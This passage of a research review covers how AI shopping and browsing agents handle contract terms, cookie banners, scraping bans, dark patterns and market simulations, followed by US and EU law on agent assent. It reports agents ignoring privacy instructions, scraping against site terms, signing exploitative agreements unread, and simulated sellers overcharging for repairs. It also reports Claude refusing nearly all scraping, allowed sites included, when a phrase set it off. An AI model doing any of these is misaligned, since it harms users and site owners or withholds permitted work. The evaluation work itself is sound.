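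A merchant's terms sometimes lack the information an agent needs to tell whether a purchase follows its instructions. In a small pilot, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026, *Get In, Decide, Prove*) wrote concrete instructions for a buyer, covering matters such as total cost and return rights, and checked whether each merchant's published terms were precise enough to show that a purchase complied. No merchant's terms were, because each left either the total price or a refund term undetermined, although one merchant's terms were clear enough to rule the purchase out. An agent that reads such terms perfectly still has to ask the merchant, guess, or decline to buy.

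### Cookie banners

Comprehension tests give the model the text to read, but an agent on the web has to decide for itself whether a request for consent deserves attention. The cookie banner is the most thoroughly tested example. In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) built mock websites where a banner blocked the page until the visitor dealt with it. They ran 24,120 trials with six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in settings such as online shopping and checking the weather.

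Without any instruction about privacy, the agents accepted cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they explicitly responded to the banner. The rate ranged from 70% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 98% for GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers told the agents that they must deny all cookies, acceptance fell to 14.4%. The design of the banner made a large difference in both cases:

| Banner design | Accepted, no privacy instruction | Accepted, told to deny all |
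|---|---|---|
| No button to decline | 100.0% | 46.7% |
| Boxes already ticked | 98.7% | 37.3% |
| Accept button highlighted | 95.1% | 13.6% |
| Plain design | 92.0% | 5.2% |
| Decline button highlighted | 61.8% | 1.0% |
| "Consequence banner", a privacy-friendly design | 24.6% | 2.8% |

Agents accept even when the design is plain and doesn't try to trick them, because accepting clears the page and lets them get on with the task. The cookie-banner logs studied by Jha and colleagues showed that people do much the same.

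The ticked boxes most closely match the traveller's damage cover. Agents accepted them more than a third of the time, even when told to refuse everything. But cookies cost the user no money, and an agent looking for the cheapest car has a reason to notice an extra $80 but not a tracking cookie. The banner results are therefore a better guide to how agents handle clauses without a price, such as arbitration, than to how they handle add-ons.

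Instructions worked very well for some models and badly for others. They cut Claude Sonnet 4's acceptance rate from 88% to under 2%, but GPT-4o-mini still accepted 47% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to follow instructions in 26% of trials, compared with 3% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so larger models don't always follow them more reliably. All six models tested date from 2024 or 2025.

The tests above used experimental agents on mock sites, but *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, December 2025) audited eight popular products, including ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet and Claude for Chrome. It took 15 measurements of each and counted only risks that a person using the same browser by hand would not face. It found 30 vulnerabilities, at least one in every product. Some agents had browser privacy features switched off, and some filled in sensitive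 personal information on forms.

The audit included pages where completing the task conflicted with protecting the user's privacy. For instance, an agent looking for the cheapest shoes might reach a shop that hid the price until the visitor entered an email address. One product, Google's Project Mariner, asked the user to decide how to respond to cookie banners. That leaves the choice with the user but brings back the interruption that people use agents to avoid.

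### Bans on scraping

*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested whether agents follow full terms of service, using bans on scraping, the automated copying of a website's content. The researchers asked agents to scrape the front pages of 1,895 popular websites. Of these, 1,626 forbid it in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a short file listing which pages automated visitors may open. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3 Max.

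When given a plain request, five of the six agents almost never refrained from scraping a site that banned it. The sixth, Grok, refrained 11% of the time. Reminding the agents to comply with the site's terms raised compliance to 40% for Claude and 27% for Gemini.

The researchers also gave the agents links to the terms and to robots.txt. GPT-5.2 then opened the terms on 83% of the sites with a ban and robots.txt on all of them, but it complied only 14% of the time. When the researchers pasted the full text of both documents into the request, its compliance rose to 74%. Gemini reached 75% and Claude 84%, while Qwen stayed at 3%. Three of the models could therefore apply the terms fairly well when given the text, but usually failed to when they had to fetch it during a task.

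The agents' explanations suggest why. Imperial and colleagues examined 1,260 violations, and the agent had given a reason in 535 of them. In about 70% of those, it had found no ban in robots.txt, concluded that scraping was allowed, and disregarded the terms of service. Checking robots.txt alone often misses a ban, because 1,024 of the 1,626 sites ban scraping only in their terms. In another 18.5%, the agent misread the terms as permitting scraping. An agent at a checkout could make a similar mistake if it relied on a short summary of the offer and skipped the contract.

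Few agent makers promise even the simpler step of respecting robots.txt. *Anumati* (2026), a paper on how agents could give consent, cites a 2025 survey of 30 deployed agents. Only six came with an explicit statement that their crawlers respect the file, and 16 came with no clear statement.

An agent can also be too cautious, but this was less common. On the 269 sites without a ban, Claude refused 16% of the time when told to comply with the terms and 8% when it had their text, while GPT-5.2, Qwen and Grok stayed below 6%. When the request told Claude to ignore the site's terms, it refused on 99.7% of the sites with a ban and 98.5% of those without one. The researchers think that the phrase set off the model's safety training, since Claude refused without considering what each site allowed.

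For comparison, 180 people decided whether to press a button that would scrape a site. Given the plain request, they declined on 49% of the sites with a ban and 39% of those without one, so they were more cautious than the agents but barely told the two groups apart. Claude with the pasted text declined on 84% of the sites with a ban and 8% of those without, which suggests that an agent that consults the terms can tell the two groups apart much better than a person can.

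The experiment is good evidence that agents may open terms and fail to apply them, but weaker evidence of how well they would protect their users. A scraping ban protects the website, and an agent that ignores one is still giving its user what she asked for. Purchase terms affect the user's own money and rights.

### Signing without reading

The most direct test of how agents handle contracts is a small part of a safety benchmark in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). In 13 of the benchmark's 300 tasks, a user asks an agent to accept an agreement that contains harmful or exploitative clauses. The agreements include a flat lease, a contract giving an employer rights over the employee's inventions, and software licences. In the lease task, the user says he has no time to read the pages and asks the agent to scroll to the bottom and sign. In the software tasks,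 the user wants the agent to tick the box accepting the licence and install the program. The agent fails if it signs or ticks without reviewing the terms or warning the user.

Six agents based on open models failed all 13 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed ten, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed eight. Systems in which one model plans the work and another does the clicking failed all 13 in every combination tried, even when Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled both roles. Tests on other tasks in the benchmark suggest that these systems failed because the second model receives only a small step, such as typing a name into a field, without the purpose of the whole task.

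The figures make agents look somewhat worse than they are. Each agent attempted each task three times, and one careless attempt counted as a failure. The agents worked from screenshots and had at most 20 steps, so scrolling through a long lease would have used many of them. The users had also asked the agents to sign, so agents that signed were following instructions. But hardly anyone asks to have terms read, so an agent that reads them only on request will do little for people who now accept terms without reading them.

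### Shopping on pages designed to mislead

Before a shopping agent reaches the terms, it may encounter dark patterns, which are layouts that push visitors into choices they didn't intend. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built four mock websites, including a shop that adds a product warranty to the cart whenever the visitor adds an item. The dark pattern succeeds if the agent checks out with the warranty still in the cart. Across six agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, dark patterns of various kinds, tested one at a time, succeeded 41% of the time.

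The agents that were best at completing tasks were also the most vulnerable to dark patterns, perhaps because an agent has to reach the checkout before it can buy an unwanted warranty. Of the warnings Ersoy and colleagues gave the agents, step-by-step instructions for avoiding one particular trick worked best, but even these cut the success of the dark patterns by only about 32% on average. A seller could also make such instructions useless by changing the trick.

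*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on nine mock marketplaces. In each task, exactly one product was best for the user. The researchers ran every task twice with the same products and prices, once in a neutral version of the marketplace and once in a version that steered visitors towards other products. The steering version used sponsored listings, biased rankings, pre-ticked extras, late-disclosed costs and four other common methods. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% in the steering version.

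Late-disclosed costs caused many wrong purchases on their own. In one version of the test, the search results showed the price of a basic model, and the price of the configuration the user needed appeared only on the product's own page. An agent running on GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-sized OpenAI model, made the wrong purchase in 35 of 60 attempts, each time choosing the product with the misleading price. StubHub's customers also spent more when the site disclosed fees late. The agent often didn't open every page and add up the totals, although this should be easier for an agent than for a person.

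Drip pricing alone reduced the larger GPT-5.6-Sol's share of best purchases from 100% to 83%, while pre-ticked extras alone reduced it by no more than ten percentage points. The test scored only which product the agent bought, so the result for pre-ticked extras doesn't show whether Sol would have unticked the traveller's damage cover.

Li and colleagues also compared generations of models, and the differences suggest that results in this field go out of date quickly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product on the steering version of one marketplace when given little time to reason. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.5 bought it 12% of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol 52%. Sol's score rose to 90% when it reasoned for longer. The cookie and warranty experiments used models about as old as the three that scored zero, and models stronger than Sol are now available, so current agents may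 do considerably better than the ones in those experiments.

Improvement on small tasks didn't carry over to large ones, though. In a catalogue of more than 2,000 products, Sol with long reasoning found the best one 90% of the time on the neutral site but in none of its 50 attempts on the steering site. In each of those 50, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought something acceptable. An agent that stops looking once it finds a suitable product will probably also stop before it reaches the terms.

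Li and colleagues tested a fixed procedure in which the agent wrote down what the user wanted before browsing and verified its choice before paying. On the large catalogue, this raised Sol's score from zero to 80%. On the smaller tasks, it raised Terra's from 12% to 67%, but Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, reached only 4%. A developer could add "open the terms and compare them with what the user asked for" to the procedure, and this would presumably work best in agents that already reason well. Stronger models and longer reasoning cost more to run, so cheap or free agents may read terms less carefully than paid ones.

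## Experiments and simulations of markets where some shoppers have assistants

An agent that reads a contract correctly may still leave its user no better off if sellers change their prices in response. Tests of single agents can't detect this, so researchers have also studied whole markets. A few of these studies involve real people, but in most, language models play the buyers, the sellers or both.

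### Real shoppers and a price-checking assistant

In a randomised experiment from 2025, 1,608 people used a $15 allowance to buy real gift cards in an online marketplace. The researchers varied the first and final prices that shoppers saw. Drip pricing, where the final price is higher than the first, raised the average price people paid for the same cards by about 10%, and by at most 13%. Randomly chosen shoppers had an automated assistant that pointed out and linked to a cheaper offer for the identical card. The assistant made overpaying 63% less common, which was enough to make transparent prices more profitable for a seller than drip pricing.

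In Gabaix and Laibson's model, by contrast, no seller gains by revealing a hidden charge, because informed customers keep buying from the same seller and avoid the charge. Because a gift-card buyer can't avoid a mandatory fee, she can save money only by buying elsewhere once the assistant has shown her a cheaper offer, so the seller loses the sale.

The assistant compared prices and did not read contracts. This was enough for gift cards, because the cheaper of two identical cards is always the better deal, but a cheaper rental car may come with worse terms. The researchers also set the prices themselves, so the experiment shows what would be profitable for a seller but not what a seller would do.

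Shoppers who encountered drip pricing trusted the marketplace less, even though outside sellers set the fees, and the assistant made this loss of trust somewhat larger. A marketplace whose customers use such assistants might therefore want its sellers to show full prices, or it might try to block the assistants.

### A simulated rental market

Huang and Xiao let the sellers respond. In their simulation, 200 renters need a car for a day of errands, and six sellers compete for their business. Language models play both sides. A renter who fails to get a car pays $120 for taxis. Sellers list a daily rate of about $70, although each rental costs them $80, and make up the difference with two hidden charges in a twenty-clause contract:

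- The refuelling charge, up to $15, applies if the tank is less than seven-eighths full on return. Only the renter can avoid it, by spending an hour of her day at the pump.
- The add-on, up to $12, comes already ticked. The renter pays for it unless someone cancels it online before a deadline stated deep in the contract, which an agent can do.

Half of the renters get an agent. The advisory version gives advice and sets reminders. The executing version can also cancel the add-on once the renter has approved its plan. A tenth of the renters never get an agent, and the researchers use this group to measure the effect on unassisted buyers.

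In each period, sellers can change their rates and fees, move a charge to a less visible place, or make cancelling harder, with advice from a pricing tool. They can't tell which shoppers have agents. Huang and Xiao ran each market for eight periods without agents, then copied it and ran the copies for 24 more periods, some with agents and some without. In some copies they froze the sellers' behaviour to see how much agents would save shoppers if sellers didn't respond.

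When sellers could not respond, executing agents cut their users' spending by an average of $13.7 a day across thirty markets. When sellers could respond, the saving fell to $8.7. Agents reduced sellers' fee revenue by $4.3 per rental. Sellers raised their headline rates by more than enough to replace this, but they also cut their fees, so overall they recovered about 55% of the loss.

Huang and Xiao had made a forecast beforehand using a simpler version of the market, in which each renter behavior occurred at a fixed, measured rate and sellers always followed the pricing tool.

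| Effect of executing agents, last eight periods | Forecast | Simulated market |
|---|---|---|
| Saving for agent users, per day | $5.6 | $8.7 |
| Rise in the headline rate | $9.6 | $4.4 |
| Share of lost fee revenue that sellers recovered | 66% | 55% |
| Extra spending by unassisted renters, per day | $3.6 | $0.4 |

Most surprisingly, the simulation shows no clear burden on unassisted renters. The 95% confidence interval runs from a saving of $0.6 to a burden of $1.3, on daily spending of about $100, which rules out a burden as large as the forecast. These renters faced higher headline rates but paid less in fees, because sellers reduced both fees and sometimes dropped them. In the earlier navigation example, by contrast, the charge stays at $20 however few people pay it.

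Results differed between the first ten markets and the other twenty. In the first ten, unassisted renters spent $1.7 more a day, with an interval that excludes zero. In the other twenty, they spent $0.3 less. Agent users saved only $4.2 in the first ten, which implies about $11 in the rest. Before running the second batch, Huang and Xiao had decided to pool it with the first, so they did not simply choose the more convenient result. But the wide gap between batches is a reason not to rely much on the exact averages.

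### Readers who fail to act

Huang and Xiao conclude that agents help by acting rather than by reading. Without any help, their simulated renters read the terms on 82.5% of days but cancelled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals. Timely cancellations rose to 93% of rentals with an advisory agent and 97% with an executing agent. Even the executing agent's own click accounted for only 57% of the timely cancellations, because the renter often cancelled the add-on herself, following the plan she had approved.

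Unlike these simulated renters, hardly any real customers open the terms. The simulation can't show how much people would gain from being told about the charge, because its renters already know about it. Huang and Xiao had planned to treat such heavy reading as disqualifying. When the model failed that test, they used a fallback they had registered in advance, and they limit their claims to people who read the terms but don't follow through.

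The small difference between advice and execution may not hold for real people either. The simulated renters nearly always followed a plan they had approved, but many people put off cancelling subscriptions they know they don't want. *Choose Your Agent (2026)*, a study of AI advisers, coaches and delegates in group negotiations, reports that interfaces, users' perceptions and barriers to adoption can keep people from getting the gains agents could deliver.

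Some of the saving also comes from avoiding the model's failures to book a car. Without an agent, about 15% of the renters' days ended without a car because the model used up its free hours before finishing a booking. Agents almost eliminated these days, which accounts for $3.7 of the $8.7 saving. Only the other $5.0 came from lower rental bills. Real travellers may sometimes give up on a booking, but there is no reason to think they do so at this rate, and Huang and Xiao warn against assuming it.

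Simulated customers can differ from real ones in other ways. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away (2026)* compares them with the customers in 2,790 real sales conversations. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for the real ones. Sellers improve their standard terms partly because they fear losing customers, so a simulated market could get that pressure wrong even if its dialogue sounded natural.

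### How the sellers' behaviour changes the result

The economic models of hidden charges assume that sellers maximise their profits. Huang and Xiao's sellers often didn't follow the tool meant to help them do this, and took its advice on fees only about a quarter of the time. In the forecast, where sellers always followed the tool, unassisted renters paid $3.6 more a day. The lack of a clear burden in the full simulation may reflect how these sellers behaved, so it doesn't refute the models. A real rental company has staff and software dedicated to setting prices.

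Telling a language model to seek profit may not solve this problem. *When Guardrails Look Effective (2026)* reports that, in simulated hotel negotiations, stronger profit-seeking instructions did not consistently change sellers' behaviour in the expected direction. When the researchers replaced the language models with scripted sellers, the same consumer safeguards helped or hurt depending on the script.

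Huang and Xiao tested the sellers' influence by replacing only the model that played the sellers. The new sellers charged no hidden fees 87% of the time and never obstructed cancellation, so an agent could save much less. The estimated effect on unassisted renters changed from a tiny cost to a saving of $2.7 a day, though the interval around that estimate was very wide.

In another version, sellers faced rule-based renters who did not read the terms. These sellers obstructed cancellation on half of the storefronts, and unassisted renters paid an estimated $5.6 more a day after agents arrived. The interval for this estimate also includes zero, so it is weak evidence of harm. But real customers are much more like these renters than like the tireless readers in the main simulation, so the main result is not very reassuring.

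Part of the explanation may be a badge that sellers could earn by listing both charges openly and not obstructing cancellation. The badge was worth about $6.50 to a simulated renter, and on average 5.6 of the six sellers had one. Customers who never look at the terms would presumably value it less, so sellers would have less reason to earn it.

In the simulation, a seller could also easily defeat an agent by allowing the add-on to be cancelled only by telephone. Renters with agents then cancelled it in time on just 13% of rentals. The simulated agents worked online, so this figure applies only to agents that can't make calls. Some commercial agents can, including the one that cancelled the Houston man's subscription by phone. Few sellers in the main simulation required cancellation by telephone, perhaps because they would have lost the badge.

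In six markets, Huang and Xiao announced that the pricing tool would set the fees from then on. Sellers then charged no fees 89% of the time, up from 19%. Over the whole run, renters with agents spent $3.8 more a day than when sellers set the fees, while the same renters spent $1.5 less in the copies without agents. This pattern, which the hidden-charge models predict, gives agent users a reason to prefer a market with hidden fees.

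### Fraud that the contract does not reveal

Huang and Xiao's sellers dropped some of their hidden charges, but sellers in another simulation kept cheating throughout. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studied credence goods, which are services such as car repairs where the customer relies on the seller to judge what she needs. Both the sellers and the customers ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

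Each customer has a problem that is equally likely to be small or big. A cheap repair costs the seller $2 and fixes only a small problem, while a full repair costs $6 and fixes either. A solved problem is worth $10 to the customer. She can't tell which repair she needs, and she must accept and pay for whatever the seller chooses. Four sellers post their prices, and each of four customers either picks a seller or stays away and gets $1.60.

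In a single round, most customers stayed away unless prices were very low or the law required sellers to fix the problem. Over 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and nearly all customers came in. But sellers that weren't told to care about customers gave almost everyone with a big problem the cheap repair, and usually charged for the full one.

Customers kept coming back even when they could recognise a seller who had failed them. In one version with self-interested sellers, the four customers together earned about $55 over the 16 rounds, compared with the $102 they would have earned by staying away.

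One rule let customers see which repair they had received and stopped sellers from charging for a different one. Customers could then tell from a seller's prices whether it had a reason to choose the wrong repair. The cheap repair costs the seller $2 and the full one $6. A seller that charges $3 and $7 makes $1 either way, so it has no reason to choose the wrong one. A seller that charges $5 and $6 makes $3 on the cheap repair and nothing on the full one, so the customer should expect the cheap one. The GPT-5.1 customers looked at whether the price was low enough instead of comparing the seller's profit on each repair.

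The same rule had helped people in an earlier laboratory experiment, where the share of customers with big problems who received the cheap repair fell from 73% to 53%. Among GPT-5.1 sellers with no particular goal, that share stayed at about 100%. Efficiency rose from 13% to 34% of the possible maximum in the human market but fell from 47% to 9% in the simulated one. A legal duty to fix the problem worked much better. Every simulated customer then took part, and no seller could leave a problem unsolved, though some still overcharged.

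The two simulations probably differ because the renter's agent could find the add-on in the contract and cancel it, while the repair customer could not tell from the posted prices which repair she needed. The traveller's agent could likewise decline the damage cover when she books. But if the company later claimed that a scratch required a new door, the agent could not check that claim by rereading the contract.

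### The first offer and the stronger negotiator

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay for an order. The customers' agents ran on models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The strongest agents came close to the best possible result for their customers when the researchers gave them the three best matches, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves.

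Customers also gained less when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Their total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, much larger than the advantage from offering better quality.

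The repair customers, by contrast, mostly chose cheap sellers. A seller with any customers typically had about three of the four. The repair customers saw all the prices at once, whereas the restaurant agents received offers one at a time and could accept one before the next arrived. Huang and Xiao's renters also compared listed rates, and they responded to differences of less than a dollar. The way a marketplace presents offers may therefore affect how hard agents make sellers compete on price. If agents usually accept the first offer, a seller has little reason to improve its price or its terms.

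Sellers in Magentic Marketplace did not adapt, so the simulation doesn't show whether they would exploit this tendency. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly.

Better agents can also gain at the expense of weaker ones. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In one version, the agents made 186 deals and the employees then exchanged the goods. Other versions ran in parallel without a real exchange, and in two of these each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

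For the same item, Opus got about $2.70 more than Haiku as a seller and paid about $2.50 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people gave the two models' deals nearly identical fairness ratings. Of 28 people who had each model once in the versions of the experiment that used both, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

The participants were volunteers trading second-hand goods with colleagues, so nobody had standard terms to negotiate. But the experiment used real people's preferences, and it suggests that customers may not realise when their agents are getting them a poor deal. A poor deal on arbitration clauses or liability limits should be even harder to notice, because most customers never find out what those terms would have cost them.

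### Better information and weaker competition

Economic models of shopping with agents suggest that finding a better match can itself raise prices. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an agent making it easier to check a seller and an agent checking more before the purchase.

Suppose five car rental companies look equally suitable to a traveller, so they have to compete on price. Her agent then reads their terms and finds that only one allows her to drive across a border, as she plans to do. She avoids renting from the wrong company, but the right one no longer has to compete with the other four for her business. If companies expect most customers to find only one suitable option, all of them can charge more. Lucier and colleagues prove that the higher prices can leave consumers worse off overall than if they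 had checked less.

Making checking easier is safer for consumers than making it more thorough. In a version of the model where all the established companies are equally good, easier checking never makes consumers worse off. An agent makes reading terms both easier and more thorough, so the overall effect could go either way. The model also assumes that every consumer faces the same search costs, so it can't show what happens to people without agents.

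What an agent learns can still affect other customers through a marketplace's records. If the marketplace records only that the traveller rejected a company, later customers may avoid that company even if they don't plan to cross a border. In one of Lucier and colleagues' simulations, about 13 companies remained in use after 5,000 customers when the marketplace recorded the result of each check, compared with about seven when it recorded only the overall result.

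In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) compare an assistant that recommends two products with an agent that chooses one. Consumers in their model pay too much attention to whichever attribute stands out, such as price, so an assistant that ranks every product correctly can still harm some customers. A customer who would have chosen the best product over a very cheap one may switch to a mid-range product when she sees the two side by side, because the best product's extra cost now stands out more. Some customers lose in this way even though the best product has become cheaper, but consumers as a group gain in these cases.

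An agent that chooses for the customer avoids the mistake of underestimating differences in quality, but it can also raise prices. When customers underestimate those differences, the better seller is under pressure to keep its price down. An agent that gives quality its full value removes some of that pressure. If good terms count as quality, a company with fair terms could charge more once agents recognise their value.

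An agent's accuracy can be a poor guide to what its user gains. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) gives an example with three options worth 100, 99 and 0. A buyer who picks the best option 90% of the time and the worthless one otherwise gets 90 on average. A second buyer picks the best option only 80% of the time but otherwise takes the one worth 99, and gets 99.8 on average.

Ning tested a small language model as a buyer of subscriptions with monthly fees, usage charges, credits and set-up costs. In one version, the model wrote out each contract's price formula, and ordinary software calculated the totals and chose an offer. In the other, the model received the correct totals and chose an offer. The first version found the best offer 84% of the time and the second 69%.

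Ning then calculated how two profit-seeking sellers would set prices and word their contracts for each buyer. In the outcome worst for consumers, the less accurate buyer gained 53 units and the more accurate one gained 33, probably because the more accurate buyer's remaining mistakes made high prices more profitable for sellers. The ranking is uncertain, because the range of differences included zero when Ning repeated the whole calculation on resampled contracts.

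Ning also proves that if a buyer in this model always calculated the cost correctly and chose the best offer, however it was worded, the seller would keep its contract simple whenever complicating it cost anything extra.

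## Who is bound when an agent accepts terms

In the simulated markets, a deal took effect as soon as an agent accepted it. In a real dispute, the traveller might tell a court that she never agreed to the arbitration clause, because her agent ticked the box and she never saw the page. The court would have to decide whether the agent's click counts as hers, which terms it covered, and whether she can still claim that a term surprised her. Courts had not yet applied agency law to autonomous AI systems when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine published *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). Most of the answers therefore come from older statutes and from cases about people.

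### Whose click it is

US legislatures addressed the basic question long before language models. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms, in the wording of the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The drafters explained in their official comments that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. They regarded the program as a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results.

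The law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* points out that this explanation assumes the programmer and the user want the same thing. But a developer might build an agent to favour a partner's shop even when another shop is better for the user. Proskauer doubts that a mismatch like this would free the user from the contract, but expects harder cases if their interests diverge further.

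The federal E-SIGN Act (U.S. Code, *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*) has a narrower rule. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't define when an action is attributable. This gap matters most in New York, because the state's own electronic signature law doesn't mention electronic agents.

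UETA also has a rule for mistakes, but it would rarely help the traveller. A person who types 1,000 instead of 100 while dealing with a seller's software can undo the order if the software gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the mistake promptly, return what she received, and not have benefited from it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) treats this as a right to reverse an AI agent's mistakes, even if the provider's terms exclude it, but the drafters limited the rule to human error. If the traveller's agent books ten cars instead of one, she probably has to rely on the general law of mistake.

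A customer would be better off if she and the seller had agreed on a safeguard in advance. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* gives the example of a spending limit. If the seller agrees to check purchases against the limit but doesn't, the customer may be able to reverse a purchase that exceeds it.

European law starts from the mandate, the authority the user gave the agent. *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) explains that software has no legal personality, so the person who consents is always the user or a human representative. The agent's acceptance binds the user only within the mandate, unless the seller could reasonably rely on an appearance of wider authority.

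Suppose the traveller set a limit of $200 and her agent accepted a rental at $240. If the agent is only a tool, she is in much the same position as someone who misread the price. If it acts under a mandate, she can refuse to pay unless the company had good reason to think the agent was allowed to spend that much. The EU's updated digital identity rules, eIDAS 2, could make it easier to settle whether the agent had authority. For example, a user's digital wallet could hold an attestation that her agent may spend up to €100, and the seller could check it before accepting the order.

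### Toomey's objection and Hoffman's reply

US law students learn that a contract depends on what the parties outwardly said and did, whatever they privately meant. Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, argues that AI shows what is wrong with this theory. Taken literally, it would require courts to enforce a deal in which one language model offered 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another replied that it accepted, even if no person wanted widgets.

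Hoffman, in *Agentic...Zombies?*, summarises Toomey's two reasons for thinking this absurd. First, words are a promise only if somebody means something by them, so if clouds happened to spell out a sentence, nobody would have promised anything. Second, the reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who rely on a promise, all concern beings with minds. Toomey concludes that courts look at outward behaviour because it is the best evidence of what people agreed to, and because a party who regrets a deal has a motive to lie about what he meant.

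A commentary from the University of Ottawa contrasts trading bots with ticket machines. The owner of a ticket machine decides on the offer and posts the terms beside the slot, but someone who deploys a trading bot may not know whether it will make an offer or on what terms.

Hoffman agrees with much of Toomey's theory but thinks the widget example is too easy. In the disputes courts are likely to see, a person or firm has deployed the agent without approving the particular transaction, and someone else has relied on the result, perhaps by shipping goods. Hoffman expects that if "my agent did it" were a complete defence, firms would deploy agents more aggressively and disclaim responsibility for them. He also points out that 49 state legislatures have already chosen to attribute an agent's actions to the person who deployed it.

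In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a refund its chatbot had promised a customer, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The ruling supports Hoffman, but only for software that a business uses to deal with customers.

The traveller wanted a car and told her agent to rent one, so Hoffman's reply seems right about the rental itself. Toomey's objection has more force against the arbitration clause, which the traveller never considered, but a person who ticks the box without reading hasn't considered it either. Llewellyn's blanket assent, which covers reasonable terms the customer never considered, fits an instruction to "rent me a car for under $200" about as well as it fits a tick. A court that rejected the agent's acceptance for lack of real agreement would have trouble explaining why a person's tick shows any more agreement.

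### Notices written for human eyes

Even if the agent's click counts as the traveller's own, it accepts only the terms that the website properly presented. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable internet user would have noticed the terms and understood which action accepted them. Proskauer reports that companies generally pass this test with clickwrap, where the user clicks a box or button to agree to the terms. Most recent disputes concern sign-in wraps, where a notice says that signing in or continuing accepts the terms, and the outcome depends on details of the screen.

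In *Skaggs v. X.ai*, a user alleged that the chatbot Grok had disclosed private information, and X.ai tried to move the case from California to Texas under a clause in its terms. On August 13, 2026, a federal court in California held that the user had never accepted the terms. According to the findings quoted in Goldman's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, the notice was in small, light grey text at the bottom of a black sign-up screen, with the link in white. Just above it was a line for people who already had an account, and the court thought a new user would stop reading there because that line didn't concern him. The court accepted that the user in this case should have expected some terms, since he had chosen to open an optional account and used it repeatedly, but found that this did not make up for the poor notice.

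Federal appeals courts reached different results on similar screens in 2026. In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks*, a divided Eleventh Circuit panel held that a subscriber to a video service was not bound by its terms. The link to the terms was in small grey text, surrounded by other notices and overshadowed by two large red buttons. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage*, the Sixth Circuit enforced an arbitration clause against a man who had used a mortgage website. The screen was fairly uncluttered, and the notice, which had a blue link, was directly below the button he clicked. The court still called it a close question whether he would have seen the notice.

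None of these users had an agent click for them. Colour, size and clutter matter in these cases because they affect what people notice, but software that reads a page's underlying text receives the same characters whether they are grey or black. Some agents work from screenshots instead, so layout may still affect them, though not necessarily in the way it affects people.

If courts kept asking what a reasonable person would have noticed, the traveller could argue that she had no notice, however clear the page was, because she saw no screen. But then sellers could hardly enforce their terms against anyone who used an agent, and judges are unlikely to accept that. If courts asked instead what the agent could find, almost any working link would be enough. Grok's grey notice could bind a user whose agent signed him up, and so could the browsewrap link in *Specht* that people had to scroll down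 to see. A company could then hide its terms from people and still enforce them against anyone who used an agent.

An agent can't make up for every badly designed screen, however. In *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, a district court held that pressing "Continue" on a 2019 sign-up screen was not acceptance of the terms. The screen linked to the terms but didn't tell users which action would accept them. An agent could read every word on that screen and still be unable to tell that pressing the button was meant to signal acceptance.

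The clause that lets a rental company change its terms raises another problem, because an agent may accept new terms just by checking for them. To compare the new terms with the old ones, the agent normally has to visit the site, and the terms of the rent-payment website in *Trimble v. Entrata* made each visit an acceptance of the latest version. In August 2026, a divided Fourth Circuit panel held that this made the company's promise to arbitrate illusory under Maryland law, because the company could change the terms at will and tenants had no way to see a change before it bound them.

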